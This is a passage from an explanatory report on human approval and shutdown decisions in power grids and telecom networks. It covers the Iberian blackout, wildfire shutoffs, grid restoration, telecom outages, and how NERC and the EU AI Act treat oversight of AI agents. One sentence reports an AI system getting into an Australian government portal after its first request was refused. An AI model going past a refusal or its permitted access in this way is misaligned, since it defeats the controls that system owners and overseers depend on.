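A reactor is simple to switch, but each one changes the voltage by a fixed amount:

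change in voltage ≈ nominal voltage × reactor size ÷ short-circuit power

Short-circuit power measures how firmly the surrounding grid holds the voltage. At a 400-kilovolt (kV) substation with a short-circuit power of 10,000 megavolt-amperes, connecting a 150-megavolt-ampere reactor lowers the voltage by about 6 kV. Suppose a controller connects the reactor at 416 kV and disconnects it below 411 kV. Connecting it lowers the voltage to 410 kV, so the controller disconnects it, and the voltage returns to 416 kV. The two thresholds have to be further apart than the voltage change the reactor causes, or the controller will keep switching it on and off until equipment wears out.

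Whether automation would have helped in April 2025 also depends on the thresholds. When the first large group of generators disconnected near Granada, the transmission side of their transformer was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's limit of 435 kV. Near Badajoz, the last reading before the second large loss was 434.0 kV. A controller set to the Spanish limit would not have acted in either place. One set to 415 kV might have connected reactors in time, but it might also have disconnected some when the voltage was low during the earlier swings, as people did.

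In its analysis of the incident, Red Eléctrica (2025) disputes how much the reactors mattered, maintaining that they worked correctly and that fixed devices cannot replace generators that adjust continuously. The point about fixed devices is technically fair, since a reactor is either on or off. But the company has an interest in the answer, because it operated the reactors while other companies ran the generators. The panel counted both the reactors and the generators among the causes.

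#### What has changed since

Power Magazine's summary may overstate the panel's call for automatic reactor control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which grid operators should analyse the approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. The recommendations are voluntary.

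Spain has so far put more effort into equipment that responds continuously. By April 2026, 12.5 gigawatts (GW) of plants were following voltage targets from the grid operator under a new service, according to Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026). Wind, solar, cogeneration and waste plants made up 4.5 GW of this. The energy ministry, MITECO, has published an amendment to the national grid plan that includes 20 new reactors, eight more with variable strength, and four e-STATCOMs, electronic devices that adjust reactive power automatically.

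CNMC also wants grid operators to coordinate reactors with transformer taps. A tap changer moves in steps and can lag behind a fast voltage change, leaving the local grid's voltage too high even when the transmission grid is within its limits. Rules from June 2025 provide for manual action when the voltage at the border between the two grids has been abnormal for 15 minutes. Red Eléctrica has proposed a shorter time. Even with a shorter wait, manual action can only help prepare the grid before a collapse begins.

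### Wildfire shutoffs

People at California utilities sometimes cut off customers to prevent wildfires, even when the grid has plenty of power. Strong wind can break a line or blow a branch into it, and a spark in dry grass can start a fire that destroys a town. Switching off the line before the wind arrives removes that risk. Californians call this a public safety power shutoff.

#### From a score to a decision

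Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, describes its method in filings with the state regulator. Its meteorologists forecast wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation for small areas. Machine learning models, trained on past outages and fires, then estimate two probabilities, which the company multiplies:

risk = chance that the line starts a fire × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic

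Suppose a section of line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire in one hour of strong wind, and each fire has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming catastrophic. The risk of a catastrophic fire is then 1 in 50,000 per section per hour. If 2,000 such sections face ten hours of wind, the expected number of catastrophic fires is 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4.

The models mark the lines that exceed a threshold, and staff check whether they can switch off a smaller area or supply some towns by another route. A senior manager, whom PG&E calls the officer in charge, then approves or rejects the shutoff. At Southern California Edison, the main utility around Los Angeles, an incident commander makes the decision. The utility has commonly used thresholds of 31 miles per hour for steady wind and 46 for gusts, with higher thresholds of 40 and 58 on sections with insulated wire.

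The regulator's guidelines ask utilities to warn emergency services and hospitals of a shutdown two to three days ahead where possible, and other customers one to two days ahead. The officer can still cancel the shutdown if the forecast improves. Afterwards, the utility has ten business days to file a report explaining the decision.

The models could open the switches automatically, but they measure only some of the possible harm. A shutoff can stop water pumps, home ventilators and the mobile phones people need for fire warnings. In late October 2019, PG&E cut off power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses. PG&E now compares the expected harm from fire with the expected harm from the outage, but someone has to decide how much harm to assign to a day without power. The officer who approves a shutoff also takes responsibility for a decision that can't be proven right, because nobody can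 show that a fire would have started if the power had stayed on.

Damage found after a shutoff can partly show whether it was needed. After a shutoff earlier that October, PG&E's patrols found more than 100 places where wind had damaged lines or blown branches into them. Some of these would probably have caused sparks with the power on, but nobody knows how many would have become large fires.

#### Relays with a fast setting

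PG&E leaves some shutoff decisions to relays during fire season. Normally, a feeder's relay waits briefly after a fault before opening the breaker, so that a fuse on a side branch can blow first and only a few homes lose power. In 2021, PG&E began removing this delay during fire season. The relay then trips the breaker within about a tenth of a second, and the breaker does not automatically reclose.

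The heat released at a fault grows with the square of the current and with time, so at the same current, tripping a line after 0.1 seconds instead of 1 second cuts the heat by 90 percent. PG&E extended its faster trip settings to about 44,000 miles of line in 2022. It reported that while the settings were on that year, its equipment started 68 percent fewer fires in the most dangerous areas than the 2018 to 2020 average. The comparison adjusts for weather, but other work, such as cutting back trees, may have contributed to the drop.

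With the fast setting, a squirrel can cut power to the whole feeder, and a crew has to inspect the line before anyone switches it back on. PG&E had more than 2,000 such outages in 2022. Suppose a feeder has 3,000 customers and a patrol takes three hours. Each trip then causes 9,000 customer-hours of outage, while a planned 30-hour shutoff causes 90,000, whether or not anything touches the line. The fast setting therefore causes fewer customer-hours of outage unless the feeder would trip at least ten times.

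The fast setting cannot replace shutoffs entirely, because it acts only after contact. A broken wire on dry soil may carry too little current for the relay to detect, although PG&E has added more sensitive detection on some lines. In extreme wind, even a brief spark may be enough to start a fire. People therefore decide whether the danger calls for the fast setting or a full shutoff, and the relay controls only the cutoff that must happen in a tenth of a second.

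### Putting voltage back on a line

After a shutoff or a fast trip, a patrol looks for damage before the control-room operator closes the breaker. The same check is needed after an ordinary lockout, including on the damaged feeder sections that FLISR leaves without power.

#### After a lockout

The control-room operator starts with the relay records. They show which conductors were involved, and a fault locator estimates the distance from the electrical reactance between the relay and the fault:

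distance = measured reactance ÷ reactance per kilometre

If a relay measures 12 ohms and the line has 0.3 ohms per kilometre, the fault is about 40 kilometres away. An error of 2 percent either way on a 100-kilometre line leaves a crew with four kilometres to search.

If nobody is working nearby and the records suggest that lightning tripped the line, the control-room operator may re-energise it after a few minutes. Operators usually energise it from one end first, so that a remaining fault disturbs only one side of the grid. They generally wait for tests before re-energising an underground cable, because damaged insulation does not heal and another short circuit can make the repair longer. With an overhead line near houses, the operator also has to consider that a broken wire may be lying in a street, since the relay's data may look the same as when a branch touches the line and then falls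 clear.

An automatic check can prevent an operator from reconnecting a line. Before a breaker closes between two live parts of a grid, a synchronism check compares their voltages and measures the angle between them, which is how far one voltage wave runs ahead of the other. Closing the breaker at a large angle would cause a violent surge of power. On 28 September 2003, a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy touched a tree and tripped. The angle across the open breaker was about 42 degrees, above the permitted limit, so automatic and manual attempts to close it both failed. Control-room operators then had to reduce the flow by other means. About 24 minutes after the first trip, a second line failed, and nearly all of Italy lost power.

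#### Crews on the line

Work on a line follows a stricter procedure. In the United States, workplace safety rules require roughly these steps:

1. The person in charge of the crew asks the control room to take the line out of service.
2. The control-room operator opens the switches, makes sure that nobody can close them by accident, and attaches tags.
3. The crew tests that the line is dead and connects it to earth.
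4. When the work is finished, the person in charge checks that everyone is clear and that the earth connections are gone, then releases the line.
5. The control-room operator removes the tags and restores the voltage.

The earth connections protect the crew even if the control room makes a mistake or a home generator feeds power back into the line. But if someone forgets to remove them, restoring the voltage causes a short circuit. European practice follows the same sequence of disconnecting, preventing reconnection, testing and earthing.

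If a line trips while a crew is working on it live, nobody restores it until the crew has answered by radio. Silence cannot count as permission, because the radio's battery may be flat or someone may be hurt.

Software already enforces part of this procedure by blocking the operation of tagged switches. Cassiadoro and colleagues propose a tool that simulates all the switching planned for a day, both in the intended order and out of order, to find combinations that would cause trouble. It could catch a conflict between two crews' plans, but it could not confirm that the last person has climbed down. Cameras and location trackers might help with that, but a tracker left in a van would wrongly show that a worker was clear of the equipment, and the few minutes saved are rarely worth the risk.

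### Restarting a dead grid

After a blackout, control-room operators have to energise thousands of pieces of equipment in the right order, and most power plants cannot start without electricity from outside. Operators can begin by bringing in power from a neighbouring grid that is still working or by using black-start plants, often hydroelectric, which start using their own batteries or diesel generators.

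A black-start plant first supplies a short line and some nearby customers. The control-room operator then extends this island to a larger plant, which uses the power to start its pumps and fans. As more plants join, the operator adds more customers, and finally connects the island to its neighbours after a synchronism check.

Each step can undo the earlier ones. The droop formula for governors gives the fall in frequency after a block of customers joins:

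fall in frequency = nominal frequency × droop × added demand ÷ running capacity

On a 50 Hz grid with 5 percent droop and 100 MW of running plants, adding 25 MW of load lowers the frequency by 50 × 0.05 × 25 ÷ 100 = 0.625 Hz. The frequency initially falls further, before the governors respond, and this may set off the load-shedding relays. With 500 MW running, the same load lowers the frequency by only 0.125 Hz.

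The size of the block is also uncertain. After several hours without power, refrigerators and heaters switch on together, so a district that normally uses 25 MW may take 40 MW. A few minutes later, its solar panels may reconnect automatically and reduce its demand on the grid to 10 MW. An experienced control-room operator adds a small block, watches the frequency and telephones the plant before adding the next.

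#### The Iberian restart

Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco and later used black-start plants as well. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received help from Spain. Power Magazine reports that several of Spain's electrical islands failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and that operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring ones. Some black-start plants had trouble starting, and solar and wind plants that nobody could control made the islands unstable.

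Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. Red Eléctrica counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations during the restart, or seven to eight a minute over fifteen and a half hours. Remote control had already removed most of the physical work, and people spent the time choosing the next step and agreeing on it with other companies.

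Software could check each step on a grid model and suggest the next one. Running the whole restart would be much harder for it, because the model has to match a grid in which the status of some switches is unknown, some batteries are running out and some plants do not start when expected. CNMC also reported problems with remote-control links to distribution equipment. A closed-loop control system would have lost contact with the same equipment, though people could at least have sent someone to look at it.

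In France, a nuclear plant can automatically disconnect when the grid fails and keep running at low output to supply only itself, so it is ready to help restart the grid within hours. RTE reports that these manoeuvres succeeded as often as expected in 2024, counting both planned tests and real disturbances.

The main weakness in restoration is lack of practice, since a control-room operator may never restart a real grid. EU rules require regular tests of the equipment and a review of the restoration plan at least every five years. The expert panel asked for realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, and for voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. The Spanish government has ordered a special inspection of every company's ability to take part in a restart.

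### The decisions side by side

The times below are typical and can vary widely.

| Decision | Trigger | Who decides | Time to decide | Already automatic | Why people decide the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered load shedding | A shortage or overload that nothing else can relieve | Control-room operators order the amount; local companies choose feeders | Minutes to hours | Relays that act at low frequency; switching for rotation | Another remedy may turn up, and someone has to choose who loses power |
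| Switching reactors in Spain, as of April 2025 | Voltage moving towards a limit | Control-room operator | Minutes, but only seconds in a collapse | Voltage response of some generators | Mainly established practice; automatic switching needs careful settings |
| Wildfire shutoff | Forecast of strong wind and dry vegetation | A senior officer of the utility | One to three days, with a final choice hours ahead | Risk scores; fast relay settings after contact | The outage can also endanger people |
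| Re-energising after lockout | The breaker has stopped retrying | Control-room operator, often after a patrol | Minutes to hours | Early reclosing attempts, fault location, synchronism check | Damage or a person near the line may be invisible to sensors |
| Ending work on a line | The crew has finished | The person in charge of the crew releases the line; the control-room operator restores it | Minutes | Blocks on tagged switches | Only the crew can confirm that everyone is clear |
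| Restarting a dead grid | A blackout | Control-room operators at several companies | Hours | Governors, synchronism checks, some plants' switch to supplying themselves | The state of the grid is uncertain and communication may fail |

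## Shutdown and exception decisions people make in telecom networks

Telecom engineers seldom have to check whether someone is touching a live wire, and they can undo many mistakes by restoring a previous setting. Software therefore restarts base stations and retunes antennas without human approval. Engineers still make the decisions when one mistake could disconnect a city or country, and they handle faults that no procedure covers.

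*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association led by mobile operators, puts fault management in the core network generally at Level 3, where rules deal with known faults and people still oversee major decisions. In NGMN's design for Level 4, software agents assess the risk of each repair, carry out the safe steps and involve a person in the high-risk ones. Engineers would also settle some conflicts between agents, for example when one is trying to isolate equipment for security reasons and another is trying to keep the service running. NGMN leaves each company to set its own approval rules.

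### When approval is worth the wait

An approval takes time, and customers may be without service while they wait for it. In simplified form, it is worth having if:

chance of stopping a harmful action × harm avoided > delay × customers already affected

The delay from waiting for an engineer's approval and the benefit of the review can both be measured in customer-minutes of lost service. Suppose a frozen base station leaves 1,000 customers without service, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to approve a restart. The wait adds 10,000 customer-minutes to the outage. If 2 percent of restarts go wrong and prolong the outage by 15 minutes, a reviewer who caught every bad restart would save an average of 0.02 × 15,000 = 300 customer-minutes, so the software should restart the station without waiting for approval.

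Suppose 10,000 customers have a fault that software could repair by changing a core router. Waiting ten minutes for a person to approve the change adds 100,000 customer-minutes of disruption. But if one such change in 1,000 cuts off 5 million people for four hours, a reviewer who catches every dangerous change prevents an average of 1.2 million customer-minutes of disruption per change reviewed. Approval is worth the wait even if the reviewer catches only one dangerous change in ten, because that still prevents an average of 120,000 customer-minutes.

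If software could reliably undo the bad core change within five minutes, the expected harm would fall to 25,000 customer-minutes, less than the harm expected from waiting. But a bad core change can also block the rollback command.

The chance of failure is the hardest number to estimate. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had rated the whole project high-risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth, according to a review by the consultancy Xona Partners for the Canadian regulator. The earlier successes were poor evidence about the sixth phase because it changed something different. Staff removed a filter that limited the routing data sent to the core routers. The excess data overwhelmed the routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

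### Stopping a rollout and restoring service

Even a good approval rule fails if people can skip it. At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an employee of the American operator AT&T connected misconfigured equipment to the mobile network. Three minutes later the network went into a protective mode and disconnected every phone. The US regulator, the FCC, found that nobody had done the required peer review and that AT&T lacked adequate controls to enforce approval of core network changes. Software could have enforced the review by refusing any change that a second person had not approved.

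Stopping a rollout is easier to automate than approving one. Suppose a company plans to update 2,000 base stations and starts with 20. If the share of dropped calls at those sites rises from 0.5 to 2 percent, software can halt the rollout and restore the old version. A false alarm does little more than delay the update. Engineers have to step in when the old version no longer works with equipment that has already changed, or when the damage doesn't show up in the measurements.

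Isolating a large node, such as a gateway that connects phones to the internet, is riskier because other nodes have to carry its traffic. If four gateways each run at 60 percent of capacity, isolating one raises the other three to 80 percent. Isolating a second would require the remaining two to run at 120 percent. An engineer may prefer to leave a faulty gateway in service until traffic falls at night, even though it drops some connections.

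Restoring service can also overload the network. AT&T needed about two hours to reverse its change but at least 12 to restore full service, because so many phones tried to register at once. If 10 million phones return and the core can register 5,000 a second, registering them all takes at least 33 minutes, and much longer if attempts time out and the phones retry. Engineers can readmit one region at a time, much as control-room operators add small blocks of customers to a restarting grid.

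### Switching off sites so that emergency calls get through

Sometimes the safest action is to shut down part of a network that still appears to work. A mobile phone can place an emergency call over a rival's network, but it generally looks for another network only when it can't find its own. If a base station loses its connection to the core network and keeps transmitting, nearby phones may stay connected to it even though no call can get through. Once the station stops transmitting, they search for another network. Australian engineers call this shutdown "wilting".

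#### The Optus outage of November 2023

At about 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, about 90 routers automatically disconnected from the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom operator. They had received more routing information than their preset safety limits allowed. Around 10 million customers lost service for much of the day. Much of the recovery was manual, and Optus told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had to visit some sites to reconnect or restart routers.

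Phones should then have used the Telstra or Vodafone networks for emergency calls. Many did, but some Optus base stations, mainly on the 3G network, kept transmitting. The Australian regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number and that Optus failed to make 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call. Optus paid penalties of more than 12 million Australian dollars.

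An engineer in a distant control centre is poorly placed to decide whether a base station that has lost its route to the core network should stop transmitting. The engineer's command may have to travel over the links that have just failed, while the base station can detect the loss itself. Stopping transmission also removes almost no service, because the site can provide very little without the core.

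Engineers still have to choose how long the station waits after losing the core network before it stops transmitting. If it waits 30 seconds and needs five minutes to return, a 40-second interruption becomes an outage of more than five minutes. A ten-minute timer would reduce the damage from short faults, but someone having a heart attack might be unable to call for help during those ten minutes.

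#### What Australia required

Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of ACMA, recommended in a government-commissioned review in 2024 that telecom operators be required to "wilt" base stations that had lost their connection to the core network, meaning to stop them transmitting. Since 1 November 2025, rules have required operators to ensure that emergency calls fall back to other networks. Optus had begun closing its 3G network in October 2024, which removed most of the equipment that had failed to wilt. Modern 4G and 5G stations can stop transmitting automatically when they lose every link to the core, so this part of the decision no longer needs a person.

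Automatic shutdown can miss a partial failure. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked emergency calls in several states while ordinary calls still worked. Because the base stations could still reach the core network, they did not switch off their signal, which would have let phones make emergency calls through another carrier. Over about 13 hours, 455 emergency calls failed. Several customers phoned Optus that day to report the problem, but call-centre staff did not pass on the warnings.

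An engineer who knew about the fault could have switched off the affected sites, but that would have cut off ordinary calls and mobile data too. Reversing the upgrade was the better remedy. The network could shut sites down automatically in response to such faults if it regularly tested emergency calls, but a faulty test might then disconnect whole states.

Whether wilting helps also depends on the customer's phone. In October 2025, Telstra and Optus found that some older Samsung models could not make emergency calls when Vodafone's was the only network available, so even a perfectly timed shutdown would not have helped those customers.

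### Fifty operators and the human reviewer

The research firm TeckNexus tracks how 50 telecom operators around the world use AI agents, and found that none had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. Its *AI Agents in Telecom* reports that at 54 percent of the operators, a person carries out every action an agent recommends. At another 42 percent, agents complete routine work and people step in for exceptions. One operator has automated further. These figures account for 49 of the 50 operators.

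TeckNexus drew on earnings calls, analyst reports and other named public sources. It scored each project on the strength of the evidence and on how much an agent completes without a person's approval, the latter based on TM Forum's levels. It left out claims it could not corroborate.

This method guards against marketing claims, but it may also miss real autonomy, because few companies publish what their software does unsupervised. The sample covers customer service and back-office work as well as networks, so the 54 percent figure does not mean that engineers at those operators approve every network repair. During a winter storm, T-Mobile's software made 30,000 antenna changes without a person reviewing each one.

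TeckNexus found no fully autonomous agent in network operations, but some other telecom services are fully automatic. It classifies an unstaffed shop run by e&, a telecom group based in the United Arab Emirates, as fully autonomous. An agent at Virgin Media O2 in Britain keeps telephone scammers talking with no person on the company's end of the line. Neither project controls a network, and confusing a scammer does no harm.

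Other sources make narrower claims that only appear to conflict with this. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20 percent of surveyed operators say they have reached Level 4 or 5 in selected domains. A person can still handle exceptions at Level 4, and Telecoms Tech News points out that the TeckNexus result is what Level 4 requires. A sponsored article in Total Telecom credits China Mobile with Level 4 in eight uses in its core network, including the monitoring of changes. That is more autonomy than NGMN describes for the core in general, but monitoring a change is less risky than making one.

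Google comes closest to contradicting the finding. Its executives said the company was well on its way to running its fibre backbone fully autonomously, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud opens up its network automation playbook for telcos*. They were describing progress towards that goal, and Google also sells the tools. Vodafone's strategy aims for a network that would choose and carry out the actions needed to reach a goal set by people (Vodafone, 2026).

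Many companies have not yet had to decide whether to remove the reviewer. Most telecom operators were still piloting agents in the first half of 2026, according to *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026).

### Proof before more authority

Renata Silva, who heads Nokia's autonomous networks business, blames part of the slow progress on older machine learning tools that could not provide reasons for their recommendations. Engineers were held responsible for actions they had no way to question, according to TeckNexus. Nokia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells newer agents that are supposed to provide reasons for their actions.

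NGMN wants companies to expand agents' authority gradually. A company would first run a system capable of Level 4 under human supervision, then widen its permissions as its record improved. Each agent would have a lasting identity, so that engineers could trace successes and failures to the right software. It would receive only the permissions needed for a task, and these would expire when the task ended. The agent would test each change on a digital twin before making it, and would leave a record for auditors afterwards.

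A good record is convincing only for actions that happen often. After a run of successes with no failures, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of successes

An agent that has restarted 3,000 base stations without a mistake probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the same agent has isolated 30 large gateways without a mistake, its failure rate for that job could still be 1 in 10. These estimates assume that future cases resemble past ones, which was the mistake in Rogers' risk score. NGMN proposes separate scores for different kinds of performance, and warns that an agent that keeps learning may fail a test it once passed.

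For rare actions, companies therefore need other evidence, such as simulations and detailed records. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* describes the lack of a common way to prove that an agent made a decision correctly, or to keep the evidence intact when one agent hands work to another. A complete log would show which command an agent sent and what data it used, but engineers would still have to judge whether the command was sensible.

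TM Forum surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 telecom operators. Its *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that 72 percent were confident their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 percent could demonstrate it.

In September 2026, TM Forum urged telecom operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). It then announced a certification programme with the consultancy Accenture. Companies would have to document who authorises an automated decision, which controls apply and what evidence remains (TeleSemana, 2026, *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA*). The announcement gave no launch date. The certification would assess how a company governs its AI, so a good result would not prove that a particular agent can safely change a core router.

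Pearce cites a recent incident in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. A log might help investigators reconstruct such an event, but only enforced permissions would prevent it. NGMN asks for both, along with a kill switch that shuts an agent down in an orderly way and saves its records so that an engineer can see which changes it completed.

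NGMN finds that existing frameworks give too little detail on how agents hand problems to engineers and how engineers check or overrule an agent's proposal. Its project leads, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, describe an unusual exception in Fierce Network's *NGMN*. Each use of a language model costs money, and an agent that exhausts its budget during a fault could disrupt live services, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it may overspend.

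### The case against approval queues

Rakuten Symphony, which sells network software and belongs to the group that runs Japan's Rakuten Mobile, argues that requiring people to approve every action keeps autonomy stuck at the pilot stage. It would instead have managers set limits in advance and review the evidence afterwards. *Self-Optimizing Autonomous Networks*, from Google Cloud, Vodafone and TM Forum, similarly proposes making network changes routine through simulation and closed-loop control.

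NGMN accepts part of this argument. It says human oversight of major decisions is one cause of slow responses and, sometimes, longer service problems. Reindl and Klas also point out that a call between two networks depends on both. If one company repairs a fault in seconds and the other needs an hour, the customers wait an hour.

Queues make the delay worse in a large outage. If agents send an engineer 60 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the engineer can clear only 30 an hour. After two hours, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours. A hurried engineer may start approving requests unread, which removes the safeguard and still leaves some of the delay.

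None of these sources measures how many minutes approvals add to real outages or how many bad changes they stop. Without both numbers, a company can't tell whether its approval rules are too strict. Many people in the industry also favor caution. In a survey of 260 people described in *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (Le Maistre, 2026), 57.5 percent said the complexities of AI agents had not been properly addressed for telecom networks.

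A company can shorten the queue for approval by approving a type of action in advance and capping its scale. It might let software make 20 antenna changes an hour and send any further changes to an engineer. On an ordinary day, that cap would limit the damage from a faulty program. In a storm like the one T-Mobile faced, which required about seven changes a minute, the software would reach the cap in about three minutes. The company would need a higher limit for storms, and someone would have to decide when to switch to it.

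## Rules on human authority and how well people supervise

An approval rule works only if the person applying it has the authority to refuse and can recognise a bad command. Regulators have focused on authority. North American standards specify who may run a transmission grid, and the EU legally requires human oversight of some AI systems. Psychologists have studied whether people recognise bad commands, mostly with pilots and air traffic controllers, and have found that people often miss mistakes made by software they supervise.

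### Who may give a command

NERC's standards bind the companies that run North America's bulk grid, roughly everything connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Its glossary defines a "system operator" as an "individual" at a control centre who operates the bulk grid, or directs its operation, in real time, so the term excludes software.

The same glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by the personnel responsible for real-time operation to change or preserve the state, output or input of a piece of equipment. A control-room operator who tells a power plant to drop to 200 megawatts (MW) is giving an operating instruction, but one who asks whether the plant could do so if necessary is not, because discussing options does not count as a command. When one person gives another an instruction by voice, the receiver has to repeat it and the sender has to confirm that the repetition is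 correct.

NERC requires companies to fill their real-time positions with people who hold the relevant NERC certificate. Candidates take an exam to earn the certificate and keep it through further training. A program cannot hold a certificate, so a company could not replace these people with software. No comparable licence exists for engineers in an American telecom operator's network operations centre.

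The standards also give these people considerable power. A grid operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Companies that receive an instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, so a plant manager can't refuse one just because it is expensive. Control-room operators also have authority over planned outages of their own monitoring and analysis tools, so an IT department can't take the state estimator offline for an update without asking them.

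### Commands from software

These rules don't forbid automatic control. Automatic generation control has sent corrections to power plants for decades, and NERC's balancing standards are built around it. NERC also has a standard for remedial action schemes, which are emergency schemes with preset triggers and actions. The reliability coordinator must review each scheme before a company puts it into service or changes how it functions.

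This arrangement is hard to apply to a controller that learns, because its engineers may be unable to list the conditions in which it will act, and retraining could count as a functional change that needs another review. As the table shows, the standards do not address a program that chooses its own switching actions.

| What the software does | Position under NERC's standards |
|---|---|
| Recommends an action | Allowed; the command that follows is the control-room operator's |
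| Adjusts plant output every few seconds | Allowed as automatic generation control |
| Acts on a condition defined in advance | Allowed after review |
| Chooses and carries out switching on its own company's bulk grid | Not mentioned; the company still answers for the result |
| Orders another company to act | Not an operating instruction, so the duty to comply does not clearly apply |
| Switches local feeders | Mostly outside the standards |

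The last row helps explain why FLISR has spread on distribution grids. Most feeders operate well below 100 kilovolts, so a utility can let software switch them without involving NERC. On the bulk grid, no rule explicitly bans automating topology actions, but there is also no agreed way for a company to show that its software is acceptable. A cautious company will probably leave the decision with a certified person.

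### NERC's position on AI

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats the software as support for control-room operators. The paper is advisory, so it did not change who may give a command.

NERC has since paid more attention to the electricity that AI uses. Its *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) discusses AI as a source of demand from data centres in the chapter on the changing grid. A survey for the report asked the industry for risks missing from NERC's list, and some respondents named the governance of AI, but it did not become one of the five priority risks. NERC also warns of a shortage of skilled staff as engineering and IT jobs merge. A company would want people with both kinds of knowledge to supervise a learned controller.

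Texas RE is one of six regional bodies that work under NERC. In its presentation to the industry, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) rates AI as a moderate risk and describes it as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. Dziho calls for models to be explainable, for people to review their recommendations, and for companies to fit AI into NERC's existing framework.

That framework may miss some changes to AI software. NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline for important computer systems, including software versions and security patches, and to authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline. For example, if an outage assistant sends its questions to a model on the vendor's servers, it might stop flagging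 a kind of outage after an update, even though the utility's own program stays the same. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with an interest in such problems, and it does not establish how often this has happened. A utility could close the gap by requiring notice of every model update and testing each new version on a fixed set of cases before using it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in supplying electricity or managing critical digital infrastructure, a term that covers public telecom networks, data centres and internet exchange points.

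In this setting, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it doesn't cover a conventional protection relay. A learned controller that cut demand to prevent a voltage collapse would probably count as high-risk. Software that buys balancing energy more cheaply probably would not, because its main purpose is economic. Telecom repair agents are harder to classify because restarting a router is maintenance, but a mistake could block emergency calls and lead to deaths.

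The extra duties may also not apply to advisory tools. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they do a narrow procedural task or prepare information for a person's assessment. A program that sorts outage requests by date would easily qualify. One that ranks alarms during an emergency is less likely to qualify, since the control-room operator may never reach the lowest-ranked alarms.

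For a high-risk system, the Act requires a design that allows people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Breaking these duties can cost up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

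The Act does not require a person to approve each action. A closed loop can comply if people can monitor and stop it, which suits a system that acts every few seconds. But the Act does not specify how quickly they must be able to do so.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for electricity and digital infrastructure. They will apply to systems put into service before that date only if the design later changes significantly. A grid operator that installs a controller in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the oversight rules.

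### New York's inventory and the missing records

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulators worry about invented answers, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other problems.

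The commission defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, this includes dispatch programs and rule-based FLISR, which the EU's definition might leave out. A utility that lists only its newer machine learning tools could omit the software with the most direct control over its grid.

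Most of the AI uses that Utility Dive mentions are outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. A mistake in these jobs can still cause an outage, for example if the software misses a tree growing towards a line, but people usually have days to notice it.

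An inventory shows where a company uses AI, but after an accident investigators also need to know what the software did. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Wilden also reports that outputs companies cannot audit are holding back wider use of AI.

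Suppose a control-room operator accepts advice to split a substation at 14:05, and a line overloads at 14:07. A useful record would contain:

- the measurements the software received, with their times and any quality warnings
- the version of the model and its settings
- the options it considered and how it ranked them
- what the operator saw, who approved the action and how long that person took
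- the commands sent and the response of each switch

If the log stores the inputs and the exact model version, not just "recommendation accepted", engineers can rerun the calculation and see whether bad data or a bad model caused the advice. Language models need extra care because the same question can produce different answers, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

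Control rooms already log events and record telephone calls. These records work well when two people discuss an instruction aloud, but they capture much less when someone reads a recommendation and clicks a button.

### One participant and seven emergencies

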